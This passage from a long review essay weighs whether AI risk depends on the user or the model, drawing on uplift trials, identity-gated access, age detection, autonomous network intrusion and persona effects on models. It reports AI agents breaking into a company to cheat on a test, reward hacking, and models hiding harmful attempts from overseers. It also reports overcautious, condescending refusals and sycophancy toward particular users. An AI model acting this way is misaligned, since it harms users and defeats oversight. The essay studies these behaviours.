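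Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They note that most safety tests still score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, and the longer tests mostly assume a malicious user. These tests miss harm that builds up over a conversation, as when a model starts to present itself as a friend only after several exchanges.

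The usual tests also assume what Ibrahim and colleagues call a "universal" user. Real users differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt their replies to what they infer about the user. Finally, the tests measure outputs instead of effects. An evaluator can classify a reply as manipulative without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision, which "is about the user, not the text". Ibrahim and colleagues also count harm to third parties, as when a manager who trusts a model's biased judgement unfairly rejects a job applicant.

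They concede that static tests work well for toxic or illegal content. They also think that once experiments with people have shown which behaviours cause which effects, evaluators can go back to testing for the behaviours alone. That would favour the capability-centred view, because much of the testing could again leave users out. But this approach relies on the quality of the experiments, and a link established in healthy adults may not hold for lonely teenagers.

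### Capabilities as sources of risk

The user-centred argument is more mathematical when applied to cyberattacks and weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts about how to estimate such risks. It describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on what attackers do and how well their targets defend themselves. A benchmark can indicate that a capability exists, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow.

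One of the methods they compare breaks an attack into steps and estimates each separately. In simplified form:

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can raise all four. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so a model's effect can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 30% chance at each, the novice succeeds about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). A model that raises the chance at every step to 80% raises overall success to about 33%, roughly 135 times as high. An expert with a 90% chance at each step succeeds 59% of the time without the model and may gain nothing from it. But if one step requires equipment that only 1% of novices can get, the novices' success rate with the model falls to about 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about bioweapons, where they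 consider obtaining materials and working safely in a laboratory much harder than finding information.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers needed to estimate risk are hard to obtain. Incident records seldom show what AI contributed, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against. As attackers adopt AI, researchers are also losing the baseline of attacks carried out without AI, so trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure what a model adds. Workshop participants also didn't agree on which mathematical structure suits which risk. The workshop supports the user-centred account of what risk is, but estimates of risk remain unreliable, so the practical argument for capability thresholds still applies.

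### Aligned with whom?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) extends the argument from risk to alignment. It starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may have different interests or better information. An AI system can be misaligned because its formal objective is a poor substitute for the real one, because people can't check what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things.

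LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which are a better record of where police have been than of where crime occurs. It sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. The residents of those neighbourhoods have the least power to correct it. LaCroix argues that a system can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another, so the useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

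The residents in this example aren't users, since the police operate the software. LaCroix's argument therefore supports looking beyond the model, but not always at the user. Measuring r(c, u) more accurately also wouldn't settle every disagreement about whether a system is aligned, because two people might agree on the probability of every harm but care about different harms.

LaCroix also proposes that alignment gets harder as models become more general, enter more settings and affect a wider range of people. He contrasts such models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has a narrow purpose and few people with a direct stake in it. Defenders of the capability-centred view expect differences between users to matter less as models improve. Both could be right, depending on what the model is used for. A model that is better at hacking requires less skill from its user, while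 one that gives better advice attracts more kinds of people with more kinds of problems. LaCroix's proposal will be hard to test, though, because he also holds that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when the objective is complex enough.

### How strong a claim each argument needs

These arguments rely on different versions of the claim that risk depends on the user. The weakest version is that risk differs between users. A stronger one is that a model's effect on risk depends on who is using it, and the strongest is that the ranking of two models can reverse from one user to another.

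| Work | Version its conclusions need | Version it argues for |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Different risks, but rank reversal for their broadest statement | Different risks |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Different risks | Interaction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Interaction | Interaction |
| Jackson and colleagues | Interaction | Interaction |
| LaCroix | Rank reversal | Rank reversal |

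Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest claim is that people must specify a context before they can "even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". But if one model were safer than another in every context, people could compare the two without specifying a context. The claim therefore depends on there being at least some cases where the safer model in one context is the less safe model in another, and Narayanan and Kapoor's examples don't include one. Their practical advice to build defences outside the model depends on a much weaker claim.

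To justify studying users, Weidinger and colleagues need only the weakest version of the claim, that risk varies from person to person. If it does, a capability score can't measure the level of risk. Ibrahim and colleagues need an interaction, meaning that the difference in risk between two models also depends on the user. If a new model reduced risk by the same amount for everyone, a test with a universal user would still measure the improvement correctly. LaCroix needs reversals, where the model that is safer for one group is riskier for another, because he denies that complex systems can be aligned in any absolute sense. He argues for reversals from the conflicting interests of different groups. None of the five works compares the risk of two models across two groups of users, which would be necessary to demonstrate an interaction or a reversal.

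### Access that depends on identity

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published in April 2026, OpenAI says that for cybersecurity "risk isn't defined by the model alone". The company says risk also depends on the user, on evidence that the user is trustworthy and on the level of access.

OpenAI had started checking identities two months earlier with a pilot that its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as "an identity and trust-based framework". By November 2026 the programme was part of Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which other customers can use only with the standard safeguards. Only Red users get fewer refusals from the more capable Astra. Organisations need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

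The settings greatly affect which requests a model completes. In an OpenAI test, standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the version for vetted users completed 95%, according to Free Press Journal's August article *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Most of that gap probably comes from the standard model refusing more requests, because OpenAI built the vetted version to be more permissive.

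The inequality for refusals shows why identity is worth checking. Say that 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask for help finding flaws in software, and that helping one attacker does as much harm as helping 50 defenders does good. Helping everyone produces 950 units of good and 2,500 of harm, so a developer that can't tell defenders from attackers should refuse everyone. If an identity check passes 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, helping those who pass produces 855 units of good and 250 of harm.

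The check is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 34% of attackers get past it. If a stronger model makes each attack ten times as harmful without helping defenders more, that limit falls to 3.4%. Knowing who the user is can make a dangerous capability worth offering, but the more dangerous the capability, the better the check has to be. OpenAI's stricter conditions for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are consistent with this.

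### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI also changes ChatGPT's behaviour for users it believes to be children. In August, Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the company was rolling out a version without romantic language or implied feelings to every user under 18 it could detect. OpenAI estimates age from the topics people discuss, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is, according to *OpenAI adds automatic age detection to ChatGPT* (ITHome, 2026), a Chinese news report from October. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave. Adults mistaken for teenagers can submit a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

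Detecting a child isn't enough if the product then responds badly. Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version came out. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that some protections worked. But when a tester posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, didn't trigger one either. OpenAI should have known from the linked account that the user was a child, so the fault probably lay in the response rather than in the age estimate. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems, which would also require knowing users' ages.

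### False identities, privacy and unequal treatment

An identity check can't establish what someone intends, so a security professional with a real job and a grudge could pass one. Since the autumn OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. The key makes it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account, but it doesn't screen out a malicious member. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification, withdrew access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply.

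OpenAI replies that it doesn't rely on identity alone. Its *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards. Approved users can still run into refusals and filters when a request looks dangerous.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a company has to find out who people are before it can treat them accordingly. Estimating who is under 18 means examining adults' habits too. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, since it would see less of what they were doing. These customers can decline verification and still use ChatGPT with the normal safeguards, but an adult whom the age system misclassifies has to provide a selfie or a document to remove the teenage restrictions.

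User-dependent access also favours some honest people over others. Individual Daybreak members need a paid plan as well as the key, and OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. The company says it uses objective criteria to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Those criteria can still exclude a capable defender who lives where the programme is unavailable, and OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. But treating everyone alike also does harm. In the invented example, refusing everyone would deny help to 950 defenders, and giving everyone access would help 50 attackers.

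### A model with bad aims

Identity checks do not protect against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. Such a model would be dangerous whoever started it, just as the intrusion at Hugging Face happened without any user wanting it. This is the most serious criticism of the user-centred view, and several of the view's advocates accept much of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. They also exclude cases where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. Their essay therefore gives little support to the view that the risk of harmful advice depends on the user. Support for that view has to come from work like that of Ibrahim and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues cover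 only part of the risk of losing control of AI, and accept that a system might deliberately evade safeguards.

LaCroix concedes less, holding that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people have specified badly. The Hugging Face case fits this description quite well, since the agents took things that helped them cheat on a test. But the criticism is about what a model does, and a model that breaks into a company to improve its test score does the same damage as one that does so out of ambition.

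A better reply is that people still oversee a model that no user is directing. If a model attempts something harmful with probability a, and its overseer stops the attempt with probability d, then

risk = a × (1 − d)

If a is 1%, a careful overseer who stops 99% of attempts leaves a risk of 0.01%, while a careless one who stops half leaves 0.5%, fifty times as much. With a model that is equally inclined to cause harm but much better at hiding it, the careful overseer might stop only 20% of attempts and the careless one 10%. The risks would then be 0.8% and 0.9%, and who oversees the model would hardly matter. The user-centred view can therefore withstand this criticism as long as some people are much better than others at catching what a model does wrong.

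## How much of a model's ability reaches the person using it

A capable model doesn't always make its user capable, so the danger it poses can depend on the user as well. The user has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it. Researchers can measure how much of the model's ability is lost along the way by setting people the same task with and without a model, and comparing their results with the model's own. Studies of misuse mostly recruit novices, a group that several safety frameworks name in their thresholds.

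### Novices at a computer

Two studies from February 2026 seem to have opposite results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices for Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could consult several leading models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

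Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate is almost certainly an odds ratio, because Zhang and colleagues give its margin of error (2.63 to 6.87) as a ratio of odds, and multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The gain is large either way, but novices with models still failed about five times in six.

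The novices also beat human experts on three of the four task sets where the researchers had expert scores. This means that a lack of training held them back much less than it used to, though they hadn't necessarily become experts, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

The more surprising comparison is with the models working alone.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
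|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Laboratory research questions | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology questions, people with models scored about half as well as a model alone. About 83% of the people with models tried to verify the models' answers, but novices have little to check them against. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models did better.

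The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had several models to choose from and couldn't know which would score highest. The exception, Humanity's Last Exam, is the clearest sign that people added something to the models, but it is also the least reliable part of the study because a few participants found its questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

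In another task set, everyone received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference too small to show which group did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants mainly had to read instead of search for knowledge. If so, much of the models' benefit to novices in other tasks came from help with finding information, which is less useful to anyone who already has the right document.

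A developer who uses a model's own score to estimate what novices could do with it will therefore usually overestimate them, at least on questions a model can answer by itself. For someone setting a safety threshold, overestimating novices is better than underestimating them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run for the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory without human guidance. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

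The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together represented a longer workflow. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) did so.

Nine completions are too few to show whether the models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In one basic task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers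 estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, though the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no benefit.

The computer study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, and better models can't explain the gap because both studies used the same generation. One difference is that people in the laboratory still had to do the work after getting the right answer, while the computer study only asked written questions. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a skilled person does the work. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became surer that they were missing out.

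### Looking for users who gained more

Hong and colleagues also tested whether users' reasoning ability, previous experience of biology or previous experience with language models changed how much the models helped, as the user-centred view predicts. None of these traits made a statistically significant difference. The trial could have detected only a very large difference between users, so this result is only weak evidence for the capability-centred view.

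Too few people finished the harder tasks, so the researchers could test for these differences only on the basic one. The models raised success on that task by 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If we split the participants into two equal halves by some trait and compared how much the models helped each half, the margin of error would double to about 30 points, because each half has fewer people and the comparison combines two uncertain differences instead of one. The trial would probably have missed a difference even if the models had raised success by 25 points in one half and not at all in the other. Even for the average effect on the main workflow, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

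The participants were also similar to one another. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the trial, which probably narrowed the differences in a skill that might have mattered. The trial included no experts, so it couldn't test whether experts get more out of a model than novices do.

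Among people with only the internet, better reasoners were more likely to succeed at the basic task, with a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.95. Among people with models, the odds ratio was 1.84, which wasn't significant. The two ratios are nearly the same, and a direct test found no evidence of a difference between them (P = 0.90), so these results don't show that the models helped weaker reasoners catch up.

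People who used the models more didn't do better either. But they chose how much to use them, and someone who is stuck may well ask more questions than someone who is doing fine, so we can't learn much about skill from this.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some readers of the trial concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice, and that text from a model can't replace it. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out where things had gone wrong (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026).

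Rodriguez and colleagues started with a task that had a planning stage, which participants could do entirely at a computer, followed by a hands-on stage. Hong and colleagues had counted a plan as correct if the participant requested the right materials. But many participants had also requested wrong ones, and some went on to use them. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on what each participant did in their last attempt.

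| People with models who... | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 failures happened after the planning stage and so looked like failures of laboratory skill. In the recount only 17 did, and the other 31 people had been following a plan that couldn't work. The 41% is an upper limit, because people who planned badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and those who planned well may have been more careful workers.

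The conversations showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse than the newer ones. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is a forecast, based on analysing an old trial rather than running a new one, but it weakens the claim that a lack of practical skill will stop novices from doing harm.

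Better advice doesn't guarantee uplift, though, because people may manage nearly as well without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which people with a little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. One group worked without a model, and another had one from the start. A third planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second, so the researchers could measure help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one.

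Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as instructions written by an expert. Yet the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of the four areas. An evaluator judging only the quality of the instructions would have overstated the added risk in the other three. The study deliberately excluded people with no training and people with a lot, so it can't show whether either group would have gained more. It also assessed only plans, and the laboratory trial suggests that being able to write a plan is well short of being able to carry it out.

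### The skills a better model replaces

The finding about poor prompts could weaken the user-centred view. If new models answer a clumsy question almost as well as an expert's question, the user's skill would matter less with each generation, and a test of the model alone would come closer to measuring what anyone could do with it.

How far this goes depends on the skill. Suppose the laboratory task has two steps, getting a workable plan and carrying it out, and the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. In this invented example, an older model gives a workable plan to 80% of people who prompt well and 30% of those who prompt badly. A newer model raises these to 95% and 85%. If everyone who has a workable plan carries it out 40% of the time, the older model's users succeed 32% of the time if they prompt well and 12% if they prompt badly. With the newer model,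 these rates are 38% and 34%.

| Invented example | Good prompter | Poor prompter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| Newer model | 38% | 34% | 4 points |

With the newer model, prompting well has almost no advantage left. Now suppose that everyone prompts equally well but their lab skills differ, so that practised people carry out a workable plan 60% of the time and clumsy people 20%.

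| Invented example | Practised hands | Clumsy hands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives 30% a workable plan | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Model that gives 90% a workable plan | 54% | 18% | 36 points |

Here the better model triples the gap in success rates, although practised people are still three times as likely to succeed. The gap grows because they no longer waste their skill on bad plans. So a better model makes a user's skill matter less where the model can do the same job itself, and can make it matter more where the model can't. Economists would call the first kind of skill a substitute for the model and the second a complement.

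This partly supports each view. Models seem increasingly able to work out what to ask, search the literature and notice a faulty plan, which were a large part of what separated novices from specialists. The user still has to handle equipment, obtain materials and work unnoticed. A regulator assessing a new model's biological risk should therefore give less weight than before to how well people prompt, and at least as much as before to their practical skills. Those skills would matter less if models could teach them well, for example by watching a novice through a camera and correcting them. In the trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image.

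### Harmless tasks, and learning on the job

The loss between model and user also occurs outside dangerous subjects. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial in which members of the public used language models to make medical decisions. The models did well on their own but badly with users. Developers wouldn't want to block everyday health questions like these, so safeguards are unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that a written test case lists the symptoms that matter, while a person who feels unwell has to work out which ones to mention.

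The medical case also shows that a model's score can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate risk, depending on the user's role. When users can't draw out a model's knowledge, a developer who relies on the score will overestimate the danger from novice attackers but underestimate the danger to patients.

Skilled users don't always benefit either. In a trial of early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI. When Becker, Rush and colleagues tried to repeat that trial with newer tools, more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). If the people who gain most stay away, the measured benefit is too low. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.

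METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone used AI. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Much of the improvement in the model evidently did reach its users in this case. But 1.8 is an average, so it doesn't show whether the better researchers gained more than the others. The pilot also compared one model with another, so it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

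People may also get better at using a model with practice. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports on a reanalysis by Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues, which found that only 10 of those studies told participants the right answer afterwards, so most people had no chance to learn when to trust the AI.

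When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's recommendation, they and the AI together tended to do better than either did alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with distinctly worse results. That would make sense if explanations mostly make advice more persuasive, and people can tell good explanations from bad only when they learn how past advice turned out. However, none of the studies varied the feedback within an experiment, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. The researchers also leave open whether the pattern holds for language models, whose explanations can be wrong as well as their answers.

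If it does hold, one-off trials understate what determined users can achieve. A malicious user may have months to practise and can learn on harmless problems, where the answers are easy to check. But feedback has to be specific enough to learn from. In the laboratory trial, participants could submit samples for testing every day and get results within 24 hours. From a bad result, they could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the problem was the model's advice or their own technique.

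### When the model works alone

The user's skill should matter least where the model does the whole job. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute hadn't deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

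A simple model of skill helps with interpreting the jump from never to always. Take the S-shaped curve from item response theory and let the user's skill s add to the model's ability θ:

P(success) = σ(θ + s − b)

where b is again the difficulty of the task. Let an unskilled user have s = 0 and a skilled one s = 2. If θ − b is −6, −1 or 4, the chances of success are:

| Invented example | Unskilled user | Skilled user | Difference |
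|---|---|---|---|
| Task far beyond the model | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Task at the edge of its ability | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Task well within its ability | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

On this account, a user's skill matters little when a model almost always fails at a task, a lot when the model can nearly do it, and little again once the model does it reliably. (In every row, the skilled user's odds of success are about 7.4 times the less skilled user's, so the choice of scale matters here too.) The claim that user skill matters less as models improve is then only half right, because skill matters more for tasks that models are just starting to manage.

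On the institute's network, GPT-6.2 Astra seems to belong in the bottom row, where an expert would have had no failures to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol could belong in either of the other two rows, because the institute tested the models without people and so didn't find out whether Sol could have succeeded with a skilled operator.

A real attacker would face obstacles that were absent from the test. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and says its results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. No security team watched the simulated network, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone attacking a real company would need to get past the safeguards or obtain an account with fewer of them. They might also have to find the first foothold themselves and avoid the company's defenders.

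Some of that takes skill, though it may not take much, and the skill is different from hacking. In the biology study, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. However, those models were from mid-2025, and OpenAI now requires identity checks for access to its models' strongest hacking abilities. Where such checks work, an unskilled person with an approved account could be more dangerous than an expert without one.

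Besides having access to the model, the user supplies the intention and chooses the target. Skill affects risk mostly by changing the chance that an attack succeeds. If a model gives everyone nearly the same chance, users still differ in whether they attack, how often and whom. Risk would still depend on the user, but a test of technical skill would no longer predict much of it. For this kind of task, proponents of the capability-centred view are right that a strong model removes the need for a skilled user, but they would still have to explain why so few people with access to such a model would attack anyone.

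Breaking into a network also has an unusually clear result, because the model can tell whether it has got in. AI developers can train models on such tasks automatically, and progress has been slower where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Many of these tasks probably belong in the middle row, where the user's skill matters most. A criminal may need to know very little to break into a poorly guarded network, but still has to supply much of the judgement for a scheme that depends on months of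 good decisions.

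## Whether a model behaves differently towards different users

Trials of uplift treat the model as fixed and measure what different users can do with it. But a language model generates each reply from the text in its context, which includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. If those differences are large, an evaluator can't measure a model's propensities once and expect the results to hold for everyone, because the model could be well aligned with most of its users and misaligned with a few.

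### From a cue to a different answer

Users reveal information about themselves through their wording and by stating facts such as their age or job. Many chatbots also keep a memory profile, a short summary of earlier conversations that the software gives the model with each new question. The model produces a reply that its training makes likely given all this text. People write differently to a child than to a professor, and a model trained on their writing can learn this difference without anyone programming it to.

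It is less clear whether the model forms something like a picture of its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on a Llama 2 model processing synthetic conversations. The best probes identified the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status 94% to 98% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then trained a classifier on only the wording of the conversations, and it came within two percentage points of the probes on every trait. The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish whether the model had inferred them.

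Steering is a better test than probing, because a probe can't show that the model acts on the information it detects. In steering, researchers shift a model's internal activity from the pattern typical of one group of users to that of another, then see whether its replies change. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applies both methods to 13 user attributes in three open models.

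In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked models to infer the students' political views from the conversations. By the students' ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini understood the views of 71% of them reasonably well, and Claude Sonnet 4 understood those of 45%. For assessing risk, a model's replies matter more than what produces them, and *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) found that most models also adjust the values they express to suit the user. The further apart two users were in age or education, the more the answers differed, whether the model got the information from a profile or from earlier dialogue.

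### Accuracy and refusals

Some of the clearest evidence that models serve certain people worse comes from older systems. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models they tested were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude 3 Opus but not statistically significant for GPT-4. The models differed even more in their refusals.

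| Share of questions refused | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The effect of the user depends on the model here, but the models' ranking doesn't change. Claude's refusal rate tripled while the other two models' rates barely changed, but Claude refused most often and GPT-4 least often in both columns. When Claude refused less educated users, Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged its language condescending, patronising or mocking about 44% of the time. In gentler refusals, Claude explained that the terminology seemed outside the user's experience and that it didn't want to mislead them.

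People seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies they invented were caricatures. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stating an identity with writing in a dialect associated with it. Two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. The same identity could therefore raise or lower refusals, depending on how the user conveyed it. Replies to the dialect prompts were also more negative, especially about politics and religion, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean better service. Haq and Saldías created the dialect prompts by rewriting one line of instructions instead of recruiting speakers.

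Users who state their profession can also get less help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small models refused more harmless requests when users claimed a professional authority that the models couldn't verify. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which a made-up persona changed whether a factual answer was correct. In 229 of them, the model withheld the answer because of what it inferred the user wanted. For example, one model correctly answered a question about Parkinson's disease when given no information about the user, but refused when the user was a retiree because it inferred that a retiree must want medical advice.

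These effects don't appear everywhere. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a Llama model 30 requests for career advice under each of eight user identities. Neither model refused any of them, though the tone varied. A plausible explanation is that identity matters most for requests a model is close to refusing, and requests for career advice are not.

Poor English also has a small effect on the quality of answers. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on versions of real writing requests that varied in fluency. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but badly organised requests tended to get badly organised replies. Improving one aspect of fluency by a point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, though a weak writer may fall short on several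 aspects at once. It isn't obvious that the models were reacting to the kind of person writing, because a muddled request gives a model less usable information whoever wrote it.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models.

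Models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Giving the model a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was the match between profile and user, not simply the extra text.

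Jain and colleagues found much larger effects with profiles drawn from their students' real conversations. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with a memory profile |
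|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |

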